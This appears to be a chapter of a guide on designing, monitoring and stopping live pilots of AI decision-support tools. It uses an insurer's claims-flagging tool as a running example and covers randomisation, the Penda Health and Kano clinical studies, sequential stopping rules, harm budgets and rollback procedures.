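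Volunteers can help the insurer find broken screens and confusing wording in the first week or two. Their results are a poor measure of the tool's benefit, because the keenest handlers may do well with anything new. *AI as an intervention* describes a similar selection bias in hospitals where only units trained to use the AI receive its predictions. The main comparison should include ordinary handlers, even reluctant ones.

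The tool should have only the authority being tested, which for the insurer means giving advice. The insurer also has to decide when the flag appears. A handler who sees it before reading the claim may read less carefully. If the handler records a decision first, the insurer knows that someone has read the claim and can count how often handlers change their minds. But this takes longer, and people may dislike reversing a decision they have just made. The insurer should pilot whichever arrangement it intends to keep.

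Recidiviz, a US nonprofit that makes software for prisons, probation and parole, limits both the number of users and the volume of cases. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, sets out the phases for a tool that transcribes and summarises officers' meetings:

| Phase | Officers | Weekly limit | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | 20 meetings | All outputs, within two working days |
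| Limited | Up to 5 | 50 meetings | All outputs |
| Capped | Up to 10 | 200 meetings | 10%, including all flagged outputs |
| General use | Up to 20 | None | A statistically meaningful sample |

The tool moves to the next phase only if its error rates meet limits that tighten at each phase, and a sustained rise in errors returns it to an earlier one. Caps on its use limit how many people an undiscovered fault can affect. But reviewers read up to 50 outputs a week in the second phase and only about 20 in the third, where they rely on an automated checker to flag problems in the rest. If 1% of outputs had a serious error that the checker could not recognise, 200 meetings a week would produce two such errors, and a random 10% review would find one about every five weeks.

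The insurer needs 13 weeks to collect enough bad claims, but people also need time to learn the tool. A sensible plan is to set an induction period in advance and exclude its data from the main result. The insurer can fix screens and wording during that period, then freeze the version. Fatigue may take longer to appear, so analysts should report results by week as well as in total.

### Randomising claims, handlers or branches

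The insurer's gate document sends half of each week's claims, at random, to handlers who see flags. This balances the claims but not the people. If the same ten handlers always see flags and happen to be the more careful ten, the tool will get the credit. There are three main ways to randomise:

| Unit | Who sees flags | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Every handler, on half of their claims | Differences between handlers cancel out | Handlers apply what the flags taught them to their other claims |
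| Handlers | Half of the handlers, on all their claims | Less carry-over | Colleagues talk, and claims from one handler resemble each other |
| Branches | Everyone in half of the branches | Least carry-over | There are few branches, and they differ |

Contamination occurs when some of the tool's effect reaches the comparison group. A handler who has seen many flags for altered invoice dates will start looking for them in every claim. Suppose the tool raises the catch rate from 71% to 80%, but handlers without flags learn enough from colleagues to reach 74%. The pilot will measure an improvement of 6 points instead of 9, and will need more than twice as many claims to detect the smaller difference.

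Randomising handlers or branches reduces contamination but creates clustering. Two claims read by one careful handler tell the insurer less than two claims read by different handlers. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the sample needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of relevant cases per handler, and the ICC (intracluster correlation) is the share of variation in results that comes from differences between handlers.

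The insurer needs about 390 bad claims per side if claims are independent, which takes 12 weeks. If it randomised 20 handlers and the intraclass correlation (ICC) were 0.02, it would need about 50 weeks, because each extra week only adds claims from the same 20 people. Adding handlers helps much more than adding weeks. If 40 handlers shared the same claims, 18 weeks would be enough.

With only 20 handlers, the insurer could redraw the two groups every week, so that everyone works both with and without flags. This would cancel out most differences between handlers, though some contamination would remain.

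An organisation can also introduce the tool in steps, which is called a stepped-wedge design. Five branches might start without flags, and every three weeks one of them, chosen at random, would switch them on. The branches still waiting provide the comparison. This design suits an organisation that cannot train everyone at once, but the flags are mostly off early in the pilot and mostly on late, so analysts have to separate the tool's effect from the season's. Because every branch is scheduled to get the tool, the plan should also include conditions for cancelling the next step.

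Unlike a simple before-and-after comparison, all these designs compare people with and without the tool over the same period. If the catch rate rose from 71% in winter without flags to 80% in spring with them, the tool may have helped, or the claims may have become easier after the burst-pipe season ended.

### What early live studies should report

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, present the DECIDE-AI guideline, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped to develop. It covers small, early studies in which an AI tool influences real patient care. Its 27 items ask researchers to report, among other things:

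- the tool's version, with the date, reason and effect of every change
- how they recruited and trained users
- how often people used the tool, and whether they used it as intended
- how often users agreed with it, why they departed from it and when it changed their minds
- errors and malfunctions, with their causes and whether anyone could correct them
- harm to patients, including indirect harm
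- usability, and how users' performance changed with experience

DECIDE-AI makes a comparison group optional. Vasey and colleagues reason that early studies are usually too small to prove a benefit and often have other aims. That makes sense for a short first phase meant to find faults, but the insurer's main pilot has to show an improvement over existing practice, so it needs a comparison group.

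DECIDE-AI also allows a team to change the tool during an early study if it does so safely and reports the changes. The guideline has no item on users' trust because experts haven't agreed on how to measure trust. A study that follows DECIDE-AI is easier to judge but isn't necessarily good. Two related guidelines, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, cover the protocols and reports of randomised trials.

### Penda Health's first studies

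Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of academic training see over 1,000 patients a day. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed AI Consult, a language-model tool that comments on clinicians' notes and plans.

In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and scored the advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one had too little documentation to assess. None of the 99 scored cases contained harmful advice, but the true rate could still have been as high as 3%, or 30 patients a day if the tool commented on 1,000 visits a day. Clinicians also ignored good advice in many of the audited cases, and they used the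 tool in only about 60% of visits.

The second version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the record. A green tick meant no concern, a yellow bell marked advice the clinician could open, and a red alert meant the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing. Early tests produced too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, so Penda's team relaxed that threshold to limit alert fatigue. Acknowledging one alert could also set off the next.

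From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode and recorded the alerts it would have raised. Penda could therefore compare how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert.

At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts had little effect. Penda watched clinicians at work and found that the tool was responding too slowly because many people were using it at once. It rebuilt the software to respond in under three seconds on average, appointed staff to coach their colleagues, and sent clinicians their own rates with a ranking against their peers. The rate then fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. A one-month pilot would have missed most of this improvement.

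The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the one-month induction period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. During induction, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, with an interval that included zero. The later figures therefore measure the combined effect of the tool, the repairs and the coaching, and might not hold in a clinic that installed the tool without the other two.

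The comparison group also helped explain a change in note length. During the study, notes by clinicians with the tool grew from about 500 to 600 characters, but notes by colleagues without it also grew, from 400 to 490. Most of the growth may therefore have had nothing to do with direct use of the tool. The tool may also have influenced the colleagues' notes indirectly, a form of contamination, since one clinician wrote of a "ripple effect" on colleagues without AI.

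Other results were less favourable. Median visits lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' behaviour was also a misleading measure of quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

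Staff filed 12 safety reports, and reviewers found no case where the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain in the comparison group, for whom the tool had produced several red alerts that were hidden from clinicians. The other was an infant in the tool group, early in the induction period, when clinicians could not reliably see red alerts. That problem at Penda is a strong reason to test the display on every workstation before a pilot begins.

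Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, carried out the study together, and OpenAI paid for it.

### The randomised trial

A trial of patient outcomes started four days after that rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in judged each case.

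Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the tool. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show a benefit. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

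The tool improved the records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. Hospital admissions and deaths were similar with and without the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Clinicians seem to have under-used the tool more than they over-relied on it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% fully and 57% partly, and the experts considered 72% of their responses unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason the tool did less than expected from the coached rollout.

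Contamination between the groups may also have hidden some of the tool's benefit. Clinicians in both groups shared clinics, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. If the researchers drew new groups, about half of the comparison clinicians had also just used it for 11 weeks. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, offers another explanation in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Many primary care patients recover without much treatment, so even much better decisions may barely change their outcomes.

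### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were 23% lower. The likeliest reason is that the two groups of patients came from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group and 9% in the comparison group, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

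| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, yet total failures are higher with the tool because more of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues' model compares patients within clinics, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. The model also allows for differences between clinicians, so one clinician with many failures has less influence on the result.

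The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but neither figure shows that the tool works. The gap between them also shows that a result based on 196 failures depends heavily on how the statistical model accounts for clinics and clinicians. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda did in its rollout, makes such imbalances less likely. Any adjustment, like the pass mark, should be in the plan before results arrive.

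### How many patients an outcome measure needs

The trial had enough patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving failures was a lot to expect from an advisory tool. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per group. Clustering then raises the total. The table uses the trial's own assumptions, a design effect of 1.5 and about 90 patients per clinician:

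| Fall in failure rate | Patients per group, before clustering | After clustering | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 | 39 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 | 180 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,100 | 110,000 | 1,220 |

To detect a fall to 1.5%, the Penda trial needed more clinicians; running it for longer would not have been enough. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinician implies an intracluster correlation (ICC) of 0.5 ÷ 89, or 0.0056. At that ICC, 50 clinicians can never provide more information than 50 ÷ 0.0056, or about 8,900, independent patients, however many patients they see.

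Measures of staff performance need far fewer cases. In Korom and colleagues' study, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 750 rated visits per group, before adjusting for clustering. Expert ratings are therefore attractive for a short pilot, but they are useful only if better-rated records reflect better decisions.

### A Nigerian study checks the ratings

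Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026) tested that link at two clinics in Kano. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The health workers' plans never affected treatment, so this was not a live pilot. The design is safe, and it avoids differences between groups because every patient has both plans, but it cannot measure how the model's comments affect patients' health.

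The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the model had helped them give better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate in the revised plans was less than one percentage point lower, a difference well within chance. Missing medicines became slightly less common, while unhelpful tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

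The laboratory results were also mixed. After the model's comments, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and each set of extra tests found one case. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative.

Academic physicians who read only the records of 59 patients found errors in a smaller share of the plans after revision, a fall of 16 percentage points. Physicians who had examined the same patients saw a fall of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues had selected these cases partly because their ratings were extreme, so the numbers do not describe typical patients. It is also unclear which group was right. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have known that a patient would not follow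 the treatment.

The health workers were also poor at filtering the model's advice. About 53% of all its suggestions would have brought their plans closer to the physician's, and among the suggestions they followed, the share was only 58%. Their review therefore gave little protection against unhelpful advice.

The Nigerian results weaken the case that Penda's better-rated records prove better care, because a tool that prompts users to write fuller notes can improve the record more than the decision. The insurer's auditors could also mistake better notes for better decisions if they judged claims from the handlers' notes, so they should check the original invoices and, where necessary, call the repairer.

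## Stopping a pilot and reversing its decisions

The insurer's gate document covers what happens after 13 weeks, but the tool could start causing harm in week four. By then handlers will have decided about 2,000 claims after seeing the tool's flags. Before the pilot starts, the insurer also needs to write down who can stop it, on what evidence, and how staff will correct the decisions already made.

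### Three triggers

A pilot can end early because of a single serious event, because the results cross a statistical limit, or because someone with the authority to stop it judges it unsafe.

| Trigger | Example at the insurer | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Grave event | The tool copies one customer's medical report into another customer's file | The duty manager switches the flags off at once |
| Statistical rule | Too many claims that handlers cleared turn out to have needed a check | Software switches the flags off |
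| Judgement | Several handlers admit that they no longer read unflagged claims | An independent reviewer halts the pilot |

One event is enough to stop a pilot only if the tool almost certainly caused it. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance for companies that test drugs and devices, makes this distinction. A single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, may be enough to point to the drug. Older patients have heart attacks without the drug too, so researchers have to compare the rates with and without it. At the insurer, only the tool could have misfiled the medical report. A customer's three-week wait for payment is weak evidence against the tool, because some customers waited that long before the pilot.

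Problems that nobody foresaw are left to judgement, and the response may be milder than stopping the pilot. The FDA lists options such as excluding the patients most at risk, changing the dose and telling participants about the new risk. The insurer could take burst-pipe claims out of the pilot, reduce the number of claims in it, or pause it. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes trials that stop enrolling patients while researchers investigate whether the treatment caused the harm. A pause would disrupt the insurer's work little, since handlers can read claims without the tool's flags.

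### Who should hold stop authority

*Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* reports that in early clinical trials the investigators or funders usually monitored the results themselves, and many other people often knew them too. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, warned that investigators who see interim results may behave differently for the rest of the trial, and advised some secrecy. In a pilot, handlers who hear that the tool's flags are doing badly will start to ignore them, and the remaining weeks will no longer test the tool.

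Many trials now have a data monitoring committee, a group of clinicians and statisticians who see the results for each treatment while the trial is running. Under the FDA draft, members should have no financial tie to the sponsor beyond their pay for this work, no other role in the trial and no known strong views about the treatment. They should see evidence of benefit as well as harm, because whether a side effect is acceptable depends on how well the drug works. The FDA has not put the draft into effect, and its 2006 guidance still applies.

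These committees only advise the sponsor and have no authority to stop a trial. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 charters, the documents that set out these committees' powers. All 13 made the committee advisory, and only three gave the sponsor or trial leaders a deadline for responding. Two covered disagreements between the committee and the sponsor or trial leaders. One provided for an outside arbitrator, and the other let the committee disband but barred its members from announcing what they had recommended. The researchers used the charters they could obtain, so the proportions may not be typical.

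The insurer can avoid this weakness by separating the power to stop the pilot from the power to restart it. A reviewer from internal audit can stop it alone, but only the chief risk officer can restart it, giving written reasons. The reviewer's bonus should not depend on the project, and the reviewer should not have promoted the tool or campaigned against it. Because the reviewer checks the figures only once a week, the duty manager on each shift can also switch the flags off if a fault appears between checks. Duty managers are not independent, but independence matters less for stopping the pilot than for restarting it, because a mistaken stop loses only a few days of flags.

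It is less clear how strictly these people should follow the written limits. DeMets (2013), in *Data monitoring committees*, objected that charters were coming to resemble contracts to be followed to the letter, which experience showed was often impossible. Ciolino and colleagues also treat statistical limits as one input to a committee's judgement. But relying on judgement also lets enthusiasts explain away a bad result. A reasonable compromise is to let the reviewer stop the pilot before it reaches a harm limit, but never continue it past one. Staff can look for an innocent explanation while the flags are off.

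### Why repeated looks mislead

A statistical test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of pilots where the tool makes no difference, provided that analysts run it once. If they run it every week and stop at the first significant result, they get more chances to be wrong. Pocock gives the totals for evenly spaced tests:

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
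|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of a false alarm here is 14%. Five tests on separate data would give 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), but each test here reuses the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm becomes certain.

Ciolino and colleagues show how this happens in a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. After 143 patients in each group, 45 had done well on one treatment and 29 on the other. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the treatments were equal, was 0.042, which is significant at the 5% level. A researcher who stopped the trial then would have reported a benefit that did not exist. The result had not been significant with 142 patients in each group. At the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups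 were larger, so it had shrunk from 11 percentage points to 4.5, and the p-value was 0.212.

Looking at results early is nevertheless normal, and often right. Of the 40 cancer trials Pocock surveyed, 33 included an analysis before the end. But of the 38 with responses about stopping rules, 22 had no such rules.

### Boundaries for a fixed number of looks

Group-sequential methods allow a planned number of looks and require stronger evidence at each, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Ciolino and colleagues compare three common sets of limits for five evenly spaced looks:

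| Method | p-value needed at the first four looks | p-value needed at the last look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | Below 0.016 | Below 0.016 |
| Peto | Below 0.001 | Below 0.05 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | Very low at first, then rising | Below about 0.04 |

Pocock applies the first method to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was about 0.039, which would have been significant in a single test but did not meet the method's stricter limit of 0.0158. It would just have met the O'Brien-Fleming limit for the last look. Because the choice of method can change the conclusion, analysts have to make it before they see any data.

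O'Brien-Fleming limits suit claims of benefit, because they make it very hard to declare success on a few early cases. Pocock's limits allow an earlier stop, so they are suitable when the concern is harm. The FDA accepts weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than because of benefit.

The looks also don't have to be evenly spaced. A method called alpha spending fixes how much of the 5% analysts may use by the time a given share of the data has arrived. If the insurer plans a look at 200 bad claims but the analyst gets to it at 215, the analyst recalculates the limit for 215. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of blood clot removal after stroke that used this method. The trial stopped for benefit at its first look, after 174 of a planned 690 patients had completed follow-up, because the p-value of 0.004 was below the limit of 0.0125.

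A pilot can also stop because it no longer has a realistic chance of showing a benefit. Analysts estimate the probability that the final result will be statistically significant, given the data so far, and consider stopping if it is below 10% or 20%. This does not increase the risk of finding a benefit that isn't there, but it sometimes ends a pilot of a tool that works. The insurer could make this mistake if it judges the pilot while handlers are still learning to use the flags, as Penda's clinicians were in their first weeks.

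### A test that is valid at every look

The insurer wants to stop a harmful pilot as soon as the evidence is clear, without waiting for the next scheduled look at the data. Abraham Wald published a suitable method, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* reports that manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War.

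The insurer applies it to cleared claims, which handlers with flags send to payment without a manual check. A clearance is wrong if an audit finds that the claim needed a manual check. The insurer decides that a wrong-clearance rate of 2% is acceptable and 5% is not. Analysts start with a likelihood ratio of 1 and update it after each audited claim. The ratio is how many times more probable the results so far would be at a rate of 5% than at 2%.

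- An error multiplies the ratio by 0.05 ÷ 0.02 = 2.5.
- A correct clearance multiplies it by 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.969.
- The insurer switches the flags off if the ratio reaches 20.

Six errors in 100 audited claims bring the ratio to 2.5⁶ × 0.969⁹⁴, or about 13, so the pilot continues. Seven errors bring it to about 34, and the pilot stops. The insurer updates the ratio after every claim, so it also matters when the errors happen. If the sixth error came at claim 80, the ratio would have passed 20 there and then. Staff can follow the rule from a short table without calculating anything:

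| Errors so far | Stop if they occur within this many audited claims |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25 |
| 5 | 56 |
| 6 | 86 |
| 7 | 116 |
| 8 | 147 |

Three errors alone never stop the pilot, even if they occur in the first three claims, because 2.5³ is about 16, which is below the stopping threshold. A tool with a true error rate of 5% would cause a stop after about 200 audited claims on average.

### Why false alarms stay under 5%

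If the true rate is 2%, the ratio has a 2% chance of being multiplied by 2.5 and a 98% chance of being multiplied by 0.969. Its average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the winnings in a fair game, where no strategy for when to stop changes the average result.

Suppose the insurer ran 1,000 such pilots, each with a true rate of 2%, and froze the ratio whenever it reached 20. The expected average would still be 1, so the ratios would add up to about 1,000. Every stopped pilot contributes at least 20 to that total and no pilot contributes less than zero, so on average at most 50 pilots, or 5%, would stop, however often analysts check. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) proves the general result that stopping when the ratio reaches 1 ÷ u keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below u. In practice the insurer's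 chance is a little lower than 5%, because the ratio usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

The guarantee covers only rates up to 2%. In the baseline audit, handlers without the tool wrongly cleared 80 of 3,680 claims, or 2.2%. If the pilot matched that rate, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as about 9%. An insurer that wants the guarantee to cover a tool that does no worse than its staff should set the acceptable rate slightly above the baseline.

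Rates between 2% and 5% are harder to detect, because the ratio tends to rise only when the true rate is above about 3.3%. If handlers stopped reading unflagged claims and dismissed a quarter of the flags, the wrong-clearance rate would be about 3.2%. At that rate, the rule would stop the pilot within 1,000 audited claims slightly less than half the time, and by the end of the 13 weeks about two times in three. The insurer could also calculate a ratio that compares 2% with 3.2%, which would need about 1,000 audited claims on average to reach 20. Stopping when the average of the two ratios reaches 20 keeps the 5% guarantee, because the average of two fair games is also a fair game. Lindon and Malek extend this idea by averaging over all possible alternatives.

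A long period with few errors also makes the rule slower to detect a later rise in the error rate. After 500 claims with five errors, the ratio is about 0.00002, and if the error rate then rose to 5%, it would take about 850 more claims to trigger the rule. Starting a new test every month solves this, but each new test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

### Late and missing results

The calculation assumes that audit results arrive immediately, in order and for every claim, but at the insurer an audit takes three weeks. Handlers with flags clear about 400 claims a week, so they clear the 200 needed to detect a 5% error rate in half a week. While auditors finish those claims, handlers clear another 1,200, about 60 of them wrongly. The delay therefore leads to more wrong decisions than any inefficiency in the test. The Brazilian stroke trial had the same problem. It had enrolled 221 patients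 by the time it stopped on the results of 174.

A quicker, rougher check can help. Suppose a second handler rereads a random sample of cleared claims the next day and spots 60% of the errors. Error rates of 2% and 5% would then appear as 1.2% and 3%, and the insurer would have to recalculate the multipliers for these lower rates. The test would need more than 300 claims instead of about 200, but each result would arrive in a day.

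Late results can also bias the test. If auditors report errors as soon as they find them but take three weeks to confirm that a claim was sound, the first results will all be errors. Four errors in a row raise the ratio to 39, even if the other 196 claims from those days later prove sound, making the error rate exactly 2%. If errors take longer to confirm than sound claims, the ratio will be too low at first. The insurer can prevent both biases by entering results in the order handlers cleared the claims, or in complete weekly batches.

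Some audits never reach a result, for example because a repairer has closed down. The plan has to specify how to count these claims. If 100 claims include five errors, 92 correct clearances and three unresolved claims, the ratio is about 5 if the three are counted as correct and about 87 if they are counted as errors. Counting them as errors protects claimants, but the 5% guarantee then no longer holds.

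The test remains valid if auditors check only a random sample of claims, although it takes longer. It fails if they pick claims that customers complained about, because these contain more errors than the rest. The guarantee also requires that each new claim has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, regardless of earlier results. One repairer who sends in eight forged invoices in a week would violate this, and the insurer might count them as a single error.

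### Raising exposure within a harm budget

A stopping rule limits how long harm continues. An organisation can also limit the amount of harm by starting with few cases and adding more as evidence comes in. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) turned this common practice into a calculation for software releases. The organisation sets a harm budget, the total loss it can accept across the whole rollout, and a tolerated chance of exceeding it, such as 5%. It then divides that chance among the stages, so each of five equal stages may have a chance of 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1%.

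Before each stage, the method uses the results so far to estimate how much harm the new version does and how uncertain that estimate is. It then finds the largest group for which the chance of exhausting the budget stays within the stage's share. The group never exceeds half of all users, since an even split gives the most precise comparison. If no group size meets the limit, no users get the new version in the next stage.

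A simplified example for the insurer, which ignores chance variation between cases, shows how the steps grow. The budget is 30 extra wrong clearances. Before the pilot, analysts are 99% sure that the flags will cause no more than 20 extra errors per 100 claims, so the first group can have 30 ÷ 0.20 = 150 claims. The results let them lower this limit to 4 per 100. The first group has then used at most 150 × 0.04 = 6 of the budget, and the remaining 24 would cover 24 ÷ 0.04 = 600 claims, so the second group can have the maximum of 500. If the limit had fallen only to 10 per 100, the first group might have used 15 of the budget, and the second group would again have 150 claims.

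In 5,000 simulated releases, the budget ran out about 1.2% of the time, below the tolerated 5%, and the result held for several patterns of data. The method failed when the new version's effect kept getting worse, because it sizes each group from past results. This is a serious limitation for a tool that people use, since alert fatigue would produce that pattern. Li and colleagues also compared the method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, where the data scientists' own schedule resembled one the method produced. For privacy reasons, they had only group totals and simulated the individual users, so this is weaker evidence than a live test.

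The budget counts net harm, so benefits to some people can cancel out losses to others. A tool that helped most customers but repeatedly delayed payments to the oldest ones could stay within the budget. The insurer therefore still needs the group limits in its gate document. It also has to wait for audits before each increase, so every step takes about a month.

### Netflix's sequential canary tests

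Netflix gets data much faster. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) explains how the company monitors canary releases of its apps. As data arrive, the software draws one band around the results of users with the new version and another around those of the control group, each wide enough to be valid throughout the test. If the two bands separate anywhere, the software alerts the developers. If the bands become narrow enough to show that any difference is below a limit the developers chose, the test ends and the new version passes.

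The test compares the whole range of results, because an average can hide a fault. One measure is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. A new version could leave the average unchanged while making the longest waits longer, and users with slow connections would suffer most. In one release, the test found an increase in this delay after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected it in about 11 seconds from the longer gaps between successful starts. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

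Lindon and colleagues also simulated 100 releases with no fault and tested each after every new pair of observations. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the releases, while the sequential test raised none. But the sequential test has wider bands, so it needs more data to detect a small fault.

The insurer can't match these speeds with 1,000 claims a week, but one form of the method suits events that need no audit. Lindon and Malek count events such as errors in each group. If each version goes to half the users and neither is worse, the next event is equally likely to come from either group, even as traffic rises and falls during the day. In one case the method took less than a second to detect a bug affecting about 60% of devices.

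The insurer could count complaints this way, since a random half of its claims have flags. If 14 of the first 16 complaints concerned claims with flags, the evidence would be about 32, and the insurer would stop. If 12 of the first 15 did, the evidence would be only 4.5. Complaints are a limited measure, though, because customers rarely complain when the insurer pays a bad claim.

### Switching off, reopening and notifying

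Stopping the tool protects only future claimants. A rollback returns the organisation to its previous version or process and, where possible, corrects the decisions that the tool has already influenced. At the insurer it has five steps:

1. The duty manager switches the flags off for every handler and records the time. Claims with a flag on screen but no decision go back into the queue.
2. Engineers restore the previous version if there was one. In a first pilot there is none, so handlers return to reading claims unaided.
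3. Analysts list every claim that a handler decided with the flags in view since the fault began, or since the start of the pilot if nobody knows when it began.
4. Handlers who did not make the original decision reopen those claims, without seeing the flag.
5. The insurer writes to the customers whose outcome was wrong.

The previous process may have its own problems, as Amsterdam found when it went back to using caseworkers. The previous version of the tool may also have the same fault, so engineers should test it on a few affected claims before they restore it. Restoring an old copy of the claims database is usually a mistake, because it would erase every payment and address change recorded since the copy was made. Correcting each record with a new, dated entry is safer.

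The third step is possible only if the log records who saw which flag, from which version, and when. The list has to include claims where the handler disagreed with the flag and claims that had no flag, since a missing flag may have persuaded a handler to pay. If the fault affects only some claims, such as those with scanned invoices, the list can be shorter. Reviewers should then check a random sample of the remaining claims to confirm that they are sound.

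The insurer should start with customers who are still losing something, such as those whose valid claims are on hold. It should write to them without waiting for a complaint, because they may not know that a tool was involved. The letter should explain in plain words what went wrong, what the insurer has changed and how to dispute the new decision, and include any payment owed, with interest. Customers who were overpaid did nothing wrong and may have spent the money, so the insurer may do better to bear that loss itself.

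Staff also have to keep following the affected cases after the stop. Ciolino and colleagues report that *EARLY*, a trial of a drug for people at an early stage of Alzheimer's disease, stopped because of signs of liver damage after enrolling 557 of a planned 1,650 people. Researchers ended the treatment immediately but followed the participants for six more months to check for lasting harm. At the insurer, audit results for claims from the last three weeks will still be arriving after the flags are off. They may reveal more customers who need a correction, and may also show that the stop was a false alarm.

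### Decisions that cannot be undone

Correcting the record does not undo every effect of a decision. A customer whose payment was late may have borrowed money at high interest or spent a week of winter without heating. A fraudster who received a payment will not return it. If the insurer's agent accuses a customer by email of forging an invoice, the insurer can apologize, but the customer will already have read the accusation.

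The simplest protection is to bar the pilot from taking such actions, so that the agent drafts the email and a person sends it. A waiting period also helps. If payments leave the insurer 24 hours after a handler clears them, stopping the pilot cancels every payment cleared in the past day, although every honest customer waits a day longer. If neither is practical, the insurer can set a lower limit for stopping. For example, a ratio of 10 instead of 20 stops the pilot after fewer errors but allows a false alarm in up to 10% of pilots.

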